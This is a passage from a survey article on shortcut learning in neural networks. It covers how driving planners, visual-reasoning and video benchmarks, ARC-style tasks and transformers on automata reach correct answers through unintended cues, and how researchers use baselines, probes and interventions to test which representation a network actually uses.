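Every episode then begins at zero, so the starting value predicts nothing, but the policy can still measure how far the robot has moved. In the apple example, the same subtraction would give raised and lowered arms identical starting readings, though a camera might still show the difference.

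| Encoding of the rail position | Success in familiar positions | Success in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |
| None | 20% | 20% |

Alvarez and colleagues stopped testing the absolute encoding in new positions because the robot moved dangerously. The policy without rail readings performed as well in new positions as in the original ones, but it drifted when it had to be precise. The researchers changed how both the state and the actions were encoded, so the gap between 50% and 20% may not be due to the readings alone. All three policies also kept absolute readings of the arm's other joints.

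These results favour keeping joint readings for precise work, in a form that does not reveal where the robot is in the room. A policy may do as well without joint readings when the cameras show the gripper and the object clearly.

### Planning a drive without looking at the road

Driving researchers found the same shortcut in a standard test based on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. A planner receives the sensor data for one moment and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. Its main score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

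*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small feedforward network, AD-MLP, on 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and turning, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network received no camera images, yet its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras. With the recent path alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m.

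The command contained part of the answer because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 m to that side in the next three seconds. They called their network an "impractical toy" and presented it to criticize the test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the recent path from the inputs, since a human had driven it, and still got an error of 0.35 m. They also checked what VAD itself was using by altering its inputs:

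| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m |

When given blank images, VAD completely failed to detect objects and road markings, but its planned path hardly changed. So VAD, which uses cameras, had learned nearly the same solution as the network without them.

The standard scores did not capture all of the benefit of seeing the road. Li and colleagues found that planned paths crossed the road's edge in 2.9% of cases for the network without cameras and in 1.6% for UniAD, a camera-based planner that also received the car's own state.

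### Why the human driver's speed gives the answer away

Tests like this are *open-loop*, meaning the planner's output never moves the car. Whatever the planner proposes, the next moment in the recording shows the car where the human drove it, at the speed the human chose.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver, travelling at 10 m/s, starts to brake at 2 m/s². Over the next three seconds the car covers 10 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 m. A planner that knows only the speed would predict 30 m, which is 9 m too far. One that also knows the acceleration predicts 21 m exactly, provided the braking continues. It doesn't need to detect the pedestrian, because the driver has already reacted and the car's deceleration reflects that reaction. In the same way, the maze robot's position still indicated which side the light had been on when the robot reached the junction.

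Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually correct. This makes it even easier for a policy to rely on its own state instead of the scene.

In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the planner's decisions and then computes what its sensors would show, so the car's speed no longer reflects a human driver's reactions. If the starting speed is unrelated to the traffic, a planner that reads only the car's own motion makes a first decision that is also unrelated to the traffic. Each decision determines the next speed reading, so later decisions are unrelated to the traffic too, and the planner cannot react to a pedestrian before a collision. Small errors also add up because the car is never returned to the human driver's path.

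AD-MLP fails in closed loop on Bench2Drive, which consists of 220 simulated routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP completed none of the routes successfully, while the best planner completed 72%.

These routes are also much more varied than nuScenes, so closed-loop testing was not the only change. On Bench2Drive's own open-loop test, AD-MLP's average error was 3.64 m, according to *iPad* (2025), even though that test looks only two seconds ahead. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another benchmark, where AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and succeeded on 1% of closed-loop routes. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop scores are still informative if the situations are difficult and diverse enough. The nuScenes result therefore reflects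 both open-loop scoring and a large share of easy driving.

Some newer tests lie between the two. In NAVSIM, the planner produces a four-second path from a single real moment, and the test simulates the result to score safety and progress. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested how much of that score depends on seeing the current traffic. It replaced a planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, which can show the road layout but not the cars now on it.

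| Information available to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Own motion and command only, simple network | 66.4 |
| Own motion and command only, full planner | 72.9 |
| Own motion and command, plus earlier drives | 91.1 |
| Own motion and command, plus current cameras | 93.7 |

The planner with memories sometimes stopped at red lights it could not see. In most of these cases, the car was already braking when the test began, so its motion again gave the planner information about the human driver's reaction. On Bench2Drive, where the starting motion is uninformative, replacing the cameras in this way lowered the scores much more.

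*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) notes that researchers still judge these planners mainly by open-loop scores. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) points out that even hand-written planners benefit on nuScenes from starting at the measured speed.

A car's planner needs to know the car's speed, which determines its stopping distance and cannot be read from a single image. Closed-loop training may let the planner use speed without relying on it as a shortcut. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a lightweight planner trained this way, by trial and error instead of imitation. The car's speed soon results from the planner's own earlier decisions, so the planner can infer little from it about what a human driver saw.

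## Reasoning and perception tests solved from the structure of the task

AD-MLP could plan a drive without cameras because the car's recorded motion contained much of the answer. Tests of reasoning and perception can also contain clues to their answers. A network taking such a test has no body and usually can't leave marks anywhere, so any shortcut has to come from the questions, the answer options or some regularity of the task.

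### Visual puzzles solved from the answer options

Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, is a grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker works out the pattern and chooses the figure that completes it. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset, contains 70,000 computer-generated puzzles of this kind, each with eight answer options. People averaged 84% on it. A designer would expect a network to need an internal representation of the rule, such as "the number of sides increases along each row", to solve these puzzles.

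RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing an attribute of the correct answer. As Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, explain, a solver can therefore find the answer by taking a majority vote on each attribute. Here is an invented puzzle with four options, where the correct answer is a large black square:

| Option | Wrong options each change one attribute | Balanced options |
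|---|---|---|
| A | Small black square | Small black square |
| B (correct) | Large black square | Large black square |
| C | Large white square | Small white square |
| D | Large black circle | Large white square |

In the middle column, three of the four figures are large, three are black and three are square, so the vote picks B without the solver looking at the puzzle. In the right-hand column, sizes and colours are evenly split and every figure is a square, so a solver that sees only the options has a one in four chance of choosing correctly.

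Networks that saw only the answer options in RAVEN, a visual reasoning test, scored over 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Each wrong option was made by changing one attribute of the correct answer, so a network can find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute. With eight options, this always works if no more than three wrong ones change the same attribute.

Other groups then changed how the options were generated, producing I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. If the new options are perfectly balanced, a network that sees only the options can't beat 12.5%. Odouard and Mitchell don't give an options-only score for either version. They report that several models given the whole puzzle scored well above the human average of 84% on the repaired versions, so by 2022 models no longer needed the flaw to beat that average on this kind of puzzle.

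The options-only score shows that the shortcut was available, but not that every successful model used it. A network that scores each option separately can't use the voting shortcut, and Odouard and Mitchell tested two such networks, MRNet and SCL. MRNet scored 73% on ordinary RAVEN puzzles, 49% on 210 new puzzles about sameness, and 44% on 80 new puzzles about progression. SCL scored 89%, 62% and 68% on the same sets. Neither network solved a new puzzle whose rule was that the inner figure had the same shape as the outer one, although both could solve puzzles where a figure stayed the same along a row. Even without the voting shortcut, the networks had evidently learned something narrower than "sameness". It is unclear how much harder the new puzzles are, because Odouard and Mitchell had not yet tested people on them.

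### Video questions answered without the video

VSI-Bench consists of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces. Some have numerical answers, such as the number of chairs or the size of the room. Others are multiple-choice questions about directions, routes or the order in which objects appeared. The test is meant to require a model to work out the layout of a space from the video.

The usual check on such a test is to run a model "blind", without the video. Using checks of this kind, *Cambrian-S* (2025) found that visual input mattered much more for VSI-Bench than for popular video tests such as VideoMME.

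A blind run shows only what a model can already answer, not what it could learn from patterns in the test. To measure how much a model could learn, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split the questions into five parts. They trained a text-only language model on four parts and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every part. This training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7.

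One simple pattern is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Another is that dishwashers barely vary in size, so the word "dishwasher" in a question about size almost determines the answer.

MMMU, a test that requires more factual knowledge, gave the opposite result. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, yet training on the test's text hardly changed the text-only model's score. Correct answers without the image came mostly from knowledge the model already had.

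Models under evaluation don't normally train on the test's answers. They can still learn the same patterns if their training questions come from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that can process video, on 10,000 such questions about other scenes:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original test, with video | Original test, blind | Repaired test, with video | Repaired test, blind |
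|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After this training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

On the original test, training added 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. Most of the apparent gain in spatial reasoning could therefore have come from text patterns.

Brown and colleagues built the repaired test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by filtering out the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess. The gap between the trained model's scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. This improvement depended on which questions they removed, since removing 54% at random left the gap at 12.4. Training still added 11.7 points to the score without the video on the repaired test, so the filters had weakened the shortcut but not eliminated it.

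Researchers were still using the repaired version in 2026, for instance in *ReTAC*. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports two models that scored 62.7 and 63.3 on the original test and 56.4 and 57.0 on the repaired one, and interprets the modest drop as a sign of genuine spatial understanding. This is plausible, but a blind score for the same two models would be better evidence, since some guessing still raises scores on the repaired test.

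### A video memory test solved with four frames

*Cambrian-S* also introduced VSI-SUPER, a harder pair of tests for what it calls "spatial supersensing," which means building an internal model of the world from a long video and keeping it up to date. In the recall test, an object such as a teddy bear appears at four moments in a video that lasts between 10 minutes and 4 hours, each time next to something different, such as a bed or a sink. The model has to choose the correct order of the four places from four options.

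*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a deliberately simple baseline called NoSense. It samples one frame per second and uses a standard image-text matching model to score how well each frame fits the words "teddy bear". It keeps the four best frames, compares each with the places named in the question, and picks the answer option that best matches the order of the frames. It has no map of the space, no object tracking and no language model.

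| Length of video | Cambrian-S | NoSense |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| 30 minutes | 41.7% | 98.3% |
| 60 minutes | 40.0% | 96.7% |

On four-hour videos NoSense still scored about 95%.

The Cambrian-S team replied that this was like using a search function on a test of memory for a long text. They had intended the model to process the video before receiving the question, whereas NoSense has the question from the start. They conceded that their paper had not made the intended order clear.

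Their objection is fair given the purpose of the test, but withholding the question would not by itself force a model to track space. A four-hour video at one frame per second has 14,400 frames. A program could store a short numerical summary of each frame and run the same search afterwards, which would require more storage but no additional spatial understanding.

The second test is to count the different objects of one kind, such as chairs, that appear in a long video. Cambrian-S divides the video wherever the next frame is hard to predict, counts the objects in each segment and combines the counts. This works if each segment shows a new room, and in the test's videos the camera never returns to a room. Udandarao and colleagues joined copies of each 10-minute video end to end, which leaves the number of different objects unchanged. With two repeats, the score fell from 42.0% to 3.6%, and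 with five it fell to 0%.

The scoring rule gives no credit for a count that is wrong by more than half, so the zero is less dramatic than it sounds. The predicted counts, which are more informative, grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats, as they would if the system counted the same chairs again on every visit. The score did not collapse like this on original videos of the same length, so length was not the cause. The Cambrian-S researchers accepted this limitation and said they had left out repeated scenes to keep the first version manageable.

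A successor by another group, *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), uses 442 real, unedited videos, some longer than four hours, with 6,980 questions. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4, and GPT-5.4 scored 34.5. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% on those.

Gu and colleagues also describe a new shortcut. In one video the camera moves backwards along a street, but the model answers "forward", apparently because a view straight down a road usually means walking ahead. They give an example of this but don't count how often it happens. Their claim that models can't recognise a place from a new angle is weaker. It rests partly on GPT-5.4's accuracy falling from 26.0% to 24.9% when they rotated the views, but both figures are close to guessing, so the model could barely do the task even before the rotation.

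### Correct answers from unintended rules

Testing models without the puzzle (RAVEN) or the video (VSI-Bench) exposed the shortcuts in those benchmarks. This check is of little use for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) because it has no answer options. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

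ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark related to ARC, groups its tasks around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) warns that one correct answer does not show that a solver can generalise a concept, because another strategy may have worked in that instance.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked three models for a written rule along with each of 480 answers. The models received the grids as digits, with one digit per colour. The researchers then judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong:

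| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Many of the human rules were too unclear to classify, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%.

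One task represents colours as digits and asks for the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent colours, sort them by digit and return the second smallest. If the colours appear in the order 3, 5, 8, the rule correctly returns 5. If they appear in the order 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but the rule still returns 5. The digits were only meant as labels, so their numerical order should not affect the answer.

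A written rule may not describe how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in 92% to 98% of cases. But in the cases that matter most, the intended and unintended rules produce the same correct grid, so a match can't show which one the model used.

In an experiment from the same paper that does not depend on what models write, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC's public evaluation tasks fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. So the digits contributed to its score, either because it used their numerical order or because it had been trained on grids in that format. It still solved most of the tasks it could solve with digits, which suggests that much of its ability did not depend on them.

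Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the tasks as images, it produced correct grids for 29.2% of them but gave the intended rule for 40.0%. It often seemed to find the rule but misread the grid.

### ARC-style tests in 2026

Leading models had nearly saturated the original ARC by 2026, and its creators had released two harder versions. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used the original to test how well newer models understood the rules. Besides producing the output grid for each of 400 tasks, models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models produced the correct grid in 63% to 89% of tasks, but passed all five other tests in only 21% to 58%.

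Part of this drop comes from compounding, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also affected which tasks a model passed. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. But on 50 newly written tasks, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time, which is hard to explain by compounding alone.

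A more direct test is to have a model apply the same rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per task. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tried, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks (0.635 to the tenth power). So it applied some rules consistently. In most tasks it had either a partial rule or a correct one that it sometimes misapplied, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

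Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. With three examples per task, it solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, more than any of the large models, which saw only three. The extra examples may have helped because many rules can fit three examples, and more examples rule most of them out.

They also found that Qwen's internal activity was more similar for tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the grids looked different. They acknowledge that this shows only that information about the operation can be read from the activity, not that the model uses it.

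None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed. But a correct grid from any model is still weak evidence of which rule the model used.

### The final state without the steps

The last case comes from theory, and its shortcut can be a correct solution. A light is initially off, and a sequence of ones and zeros controls it. Each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it alone. Whether the light is on at the end depends only on the *parity* of the sequence, which is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones.

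The obvious method is to keep track of the light. At each step the new state q(t) depends only on the previous state and the current input σ(t):

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)).

The function δ updates the state. A system of this kind with finitely many states, such as Kim's two-state maze controllers, is a finite automaton. A recurrent network can apply δ once per input, so a sequence of 100 inputs takes 100 steps. A transformer processes all the inputs at once through a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of inputs. A designer who expected a transformer to carry the state of the light from each step to the next would conclude that it must fail on long sequences.

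Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved otherwise. One shortcut works in pairs, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also describes. Take the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0. The first layer computes the parity of each neighbouring pair, the second combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours:

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
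| Input | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| First | 1 0 1 0 |
| Second | 1 1 |
| Third | 0 |

The sequence has four ones, so the light is off, and three layers have replaced eight steps. Doubling the sequence length adds only one layer, so 100 inputs need seven layers and a million need 20.

The same trick works for any finite automaton. Each input stands for a change of state, such as "flip" or "leave alone". Two consecutive changes combine into one, and it doesn't matter which neighbours the network combines first. The network can therefore find the final state without representing the intermediate ones.

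Parity has an even shorter solution, with just one layer. A transformer's attention mechanism can average all the inputs so far. Multiplying the average of the ones and zeros by the number of inputs gives the number of ones. The rest of the layer then maps odd counts to "on" and even counts to "off".

Liu and colleagues proved three main results about how many layers a transformer needs for a sequence of length T:

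| Type of automaton | Layers needed |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Grows with log T |
| "Solvable" automata, including parity | Fixed, however long the sequence |
| Non-solvable automata | No fixed number is enough, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false |

In algebra, an automaton is called "solvable" roughly when one can build it from simple counters and resettable memory cells. Tracking every possible reordering of five objects is a non-solvable task.

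A proof that a solution exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best network got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. These networks could not have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, and parity alone has about 10³⁰ of that length. Training was unstable, though, and these figures are for the best of 20 attempts.

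The networks failed on unfamiliar inputs. In training, each input had an even chance of being 1, so a sequence of 100 almost always contained between 35 and 65 ones. Tracking the light works the same way however many ones there are, but a network that counts them must also learn which counts are odd and which are even, and its training had almost certainly never included a count of 80. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from a half, and the errors were concentrated on unusual counts. This suggests that the networks were counting, although Liu and colleagues did not trace the full computation inside them.

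Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, which is recurrent, remained perfect in both tests.

Liu and colleagues avoided the failures by training other transformers to write down the state after every input and to attend mainly to recent positions. These networks learned the step-by-step solution and remained accurate on unusual counts and longer sequences. They were slower than networks that used the shortcut, because they again needed one step per input.

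*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that language models that learned to track reorderings used one of two shortcuts. Some combined neighbouring reorderings across layers, much as in the table of pairs. Others first computed a parity, which narrows down the answer, and then worked out the rest. Models that used the first method tended to generalise better.

It is still hard to predict when a transformer will handle sequences longer than those it was trained on. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two nearly identical tasks: recognising strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and recognising strings made of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers' ability to handle longer strings differs sharply between the two, and earlier results about what transformers can represent do not explain why.

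## How to tell which representation a network uses

A network's score does not reveal how it solves a task, so researchers have to test that separately. Their main tests run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a baseline without memory or without some input | Whether a network can solve the task without it | How a network that has it solves the task |
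| Give otherwise equal agents more or less information | Whether the missing information affects the score | Where an agent keeps that information |
| Freeze or randomise the body | Whether a trained network relies on its body to carry the information | What else the network could have learned |
| Probe the internal activity | Whether the information is readable there | Whether the network uses it |
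| Change the internal activity | Whether that activity affects behaviour | What exactly the activity represents |

### Baselines and the level of chance

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified T-maze in which an agent can only step forward or turn. The agent's position along the corridor is the same after either cue, so it cannot use its position to remember the cue. With corridors of fixed length, a memoryless network turned correctly half the time and an LSTM did so every time.

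A transformer-based agent with a memory did no better than chance in the same maze. It always solved another memory task, in which rewards were frequent, and Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it learns poorly when rewards are rare. In the maze it did not learn to use its memory, just as the LSTM did not in Zhang and colleagues' peg task.

A baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. When corridor lengths varied, the memoryless network succeeded only about 25% of the time, although always turning left at the junction would have succeeded 50% of the time. The network evidently had some problem besides the missing cue, and comparing a memory agent with a baseline like that exaggerates the value of memory.

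Chance accuracy is harder to calculate when a policy prefers some options to others. In a task from *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a block starts on one of four pads. A simulated two-armed robot has to carry the block to the middle, push a button and then return the block to its original pad. By then the cameras no longer show where the block came from. A "stateless" policy, which received only the current images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction, chose the correct pad in 13 of 50 trials.

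Evenly spread guesses would be right 12.5 times on average. But suppose the block starts on pad A in 20 trials and on each of the other pads in 10. A robot that always chooses pad A is then right 20 times without remembering anything. In general, if the block starts on pad i in s_i of N trials and the policy returns it to pad i in r_i of them, a policy that ignores the starting pad should be right about

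Σ s_i · r_i / N

times. From the stateless policy's own preference among the pads, Pala and colleagues calculated that it would be right 13.8 times if its choices had nothing to do with the starting pad. Its 13 correct choices therefore give no sign that it was tracking the cue. Their policy with memory was right 37 times, against 14.5 expected from its own preference.

Fifty trials are too few to rule out a weak influence of the cue. A policy that followed the cue in 10% of trials and its habit in the rest would average 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 13.8 ≈ 17.4 correct choices, so a result of 13 would not be very surprising. At 20%, the average would be 21, and 13 would be unlikely.

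Counting choices was more informative here than counting completed tasks. The stateless policy completed 3 trials and the policy with memory completed 20. Both failed mostly because they often reached the correct pad but didn't release the block. In another task, the robot had to move one of two identical blocks, and the correct choice depended only on the starting layout. The stateless policy moved a block in 40 trials. It chose the left block in 37 of those trials and the correct block in 20, which is about what a fixed preference would produce.

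### Memory improvability

Tao and colleagues call a task *memory improvable* if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, all else being roughly equal. Their example is Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. In another, it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would provide. In the easiest, it also sees the ships.

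An agent that learns to remember should be able to improve on the score from the hardest version and reach the score with the grid of earlier shots. It usually shouldn't be able to reach the score with visible ships, because memory can't reveal where the ships are. If the score is the same in the hardest version and with the grid, a recurrent network's better score must have some other cause, as in the walking tasks where recurrent networks beat memoryless ones that received the full state.

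Holding all else equal is difficult. Tao and colleagues found that scores also depended on the width of the network and on how many copies of the environment ran in parallel during training. They recommend fixing such settings for each task before comparing algorithms. A policy may also need training to use added information. When Pala and colleagues gave their stateless policy written hints that included the block's original pad, its average success across five tasks fell from 6.4% to 2.0%. The policy had never trained with hints, so it could make little use of them.

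Memory improvability is a property of a task and a training set-up, so it doesn't show where a particular network keeps its information. The floor already includes whatever a memoryless agent can achieve by storing information outside itself. In the simple T-maze, a robot that can follow the wall on the lit side closes most of the gap without any internal memory. Martin and colleagues compare an environment with copies that lack its artifacts, which applies the same logic to the surroundings instead of the agent's input.

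### Closing a route through the body

When a memoryless network succeeds at a memory task, the next step is to find what carries the information. To do this, Zhang and colleagues froze their robot arm while the cue was available, Kim made the maze robot drive straight ahead, and Carvalho and Nolfi picked robots up and put them down elsewhere.

According to *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, such maze robots store the cue in their relation to the corridor, so moving the walls should work as well as moving the robot.

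Blocking one way of solving a task during training shows whether a network can learn another. If it is blocked only after training, the result shows what the network relies on, provided the disturbance does no other harm. The network may also fail because it has never been in such a position before. One control is to apply the same disturbance in trials where the cue stays visible. If performance drops there too, the loss of stored information cannot be the whole explanation.

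### Why a successful probe does not show use

Suppose a maze robot's network has two internal units. The unit h₁ follows a wall sensor, and h₂ is +1 after a right light and −1 after a left one. The robot turns according to

turn = sign(h₁).

A probe can read the light from h₂ with perfect accuracy, but changing h₂ never changes the turn.

A failed probe is also weak evidence. If the network encoded the light by whether h₁ and h₂ agree, no linear probe could read it reliably, even though h₁ and h₂ together would fully specify it.

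Navigation adds a problem for probing, because researchers have to relate an agent's activity to the route it takes. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained recurrent agents to find a goal in random 10 × 10 mazes. After each success, the agent went back to the start with its internal state intact, and its routes became shorter. Li and Liu turned each route into a small image and looked for patterns in the network's activity that varied with patterns in the images. The first five to ten pairs of patterns had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9.

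Li and Liu also examined a comparison network whose activity was random except where it had to produce particular actions. Its first few pairs also correlated strongly, and only the later pairs differed from those of the trained network. Any activity that produces the route will therefore show some of the correlation. They acknowledge that even a correlation of 0.9 could mean that the activity merely accompanies the behaviour.

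### Changing internal activity

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing the activity that encodes it and checking whether behaviour changes accordingly. Jung and Park did something similar when they exchanged joint values in a humanoid's starting pose. Without an intervention, the role of a variable that can be read from the network's activity remains uncertain, as with the counter in Deverett and colleagues' recurrent agent.

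Li and Liu replaced an agent's internal activity with activity that corresponded to the best route through the maze:

| Internal activity | Typical number of steps before the agent settled on a route |
|---|---|
| Normal | 250 |
| Activity for the best route | 50 |
| Same, with everything randomised except the patterns that correlate with routes | 50 |
| Same, with only those patterns randomised | 250 |

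The correlated patterns evidently contained what the agent needed to skip most of its exploration. Li and Liu describe the last result as a collapse in performance, but 250 steps is normal. Without the benefit of the inserted activity, the agent learned the maze as usual.

They also conclude that the network had internalised direction and distance. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a stored sequence of turns for that maze would have had the same effect. One could tell which the network used by moving the start or the goal after inserting the activity.

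### Information with two routes

Removing one component and finding no effect does not show that the network ignores it. Suppose a robot turns according to

turn = sign(a + b),

where a and b are both +1 after a right light and −1 after a left one. If we set a to zero, b still produces the correct turn, and if we set b to zero, a does. Two separate ablations would suggest that the robot uses neither. When we set both to zero, it is left guessing.

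The policy with memory in Pala and colleagues' experiments has two stores. One updates throughout the task, and the other keeps a compact summary of the first camera images. When the robot had to return a block to the pad it came from, this policy succeeded in 40% of trials, a version without the summary in 34%, and the stateless policy, with neither store, in 6%. The small drop from leaving out the summary shows only that the updating store can largely replace it, since that store can also record which pad the block came from. In a task where the robot had to swap two blocks, leaving out the summary reduced success from 56% to 16%.

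These versions were trained separately, so each could adapt to what it lacked. Finding out what the full policy relies on would require disabling its stores after training, one at a time and then together.

Pala and colleagues made one change to the trained policy, letting the updating store carry over from one trial to the next. Success at returning the block fell from 40% to 18%. The leftover contents may have directed the policy to the wrong pad, or they may have disrupted it only because they were unfamiliar, since the store was always reset in training. Counting how often the robot chose the previous trial's pad would help distinguish these explanations.

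### A map in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known case in which researchers found the expected representation. They trained LSTM agents to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall. In unfamiliar houses, they reached the goal in 95% of trials, with a path efficiency of 63%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

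An agent can reach the goal without a map. A simple "Bug" algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past. When the researchers specified which way to turn at each wall, the algorithm reached every goal, with an efficiency of 46%. The blind agents took shorter routes without that help, which a map might explain.

Wijmans and colleagues then limited how many past steps the agent could remember. With only the current observation, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until it could remember about 1,000 steps. The agent was therefore using information from far back in its journey, though this test doesn't show what form that information took.

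Researchers trained probes to examine the form of the representation in the agent's memory. A linear probe predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and a probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The agent cannot detect a collision from a single observation of its position, because it has to register that it moved less than expected.

Another probe used the agent's memory to reconstruct a floor plan of the area around its route. The overlap with the true plan (the area they shared divided by the area that either covered) averaged 32.5%. Because the state of any recurrent network depends on where it has been, the probe was also tested on the memory of an untrained network moved along the same route, and the overlap was 12.5%. The trained agent's memory did not supply the whole plan. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the probe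 tended to draw a parallel wall opposite, presumably because it had learned that houses have corridors.

After a blind agent had reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the original starting point. The second agent's efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first. The transplanted memory explained only part of that gain, since agents that began with an empty memory scored only 13 points lower. The transplanted memory was just as useful for travelling from the goal back to the start. The second agent also cut out the first one's detours, sometimes by going through places the first had never visited, which a stored list of moves would not easily explain.

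However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use transplanted memories, so the transplant, like a probe, shows what another network can extract from the memory. The first agent may not have used all of that information. Limiting the memory's length showed that the first agent needed information from its past, but not that it used a map. A more direct test would be to alter the part of its memory that records a blocked passage and see whether it changes course.

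### Navigation without a map

*Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (Govoni and Romanczuk, 2025) trained agents to find a hidden patch in a square arena from any starting position. The four walls looked different from one another. Each agent saw along a few rays, typically eight, and each ray showed which wall it hit but not how far away the wall was. A feedforward network turned this view into a turning angle and a speed, and an evolutionary algorithm trained the network to reach the patch quickly.

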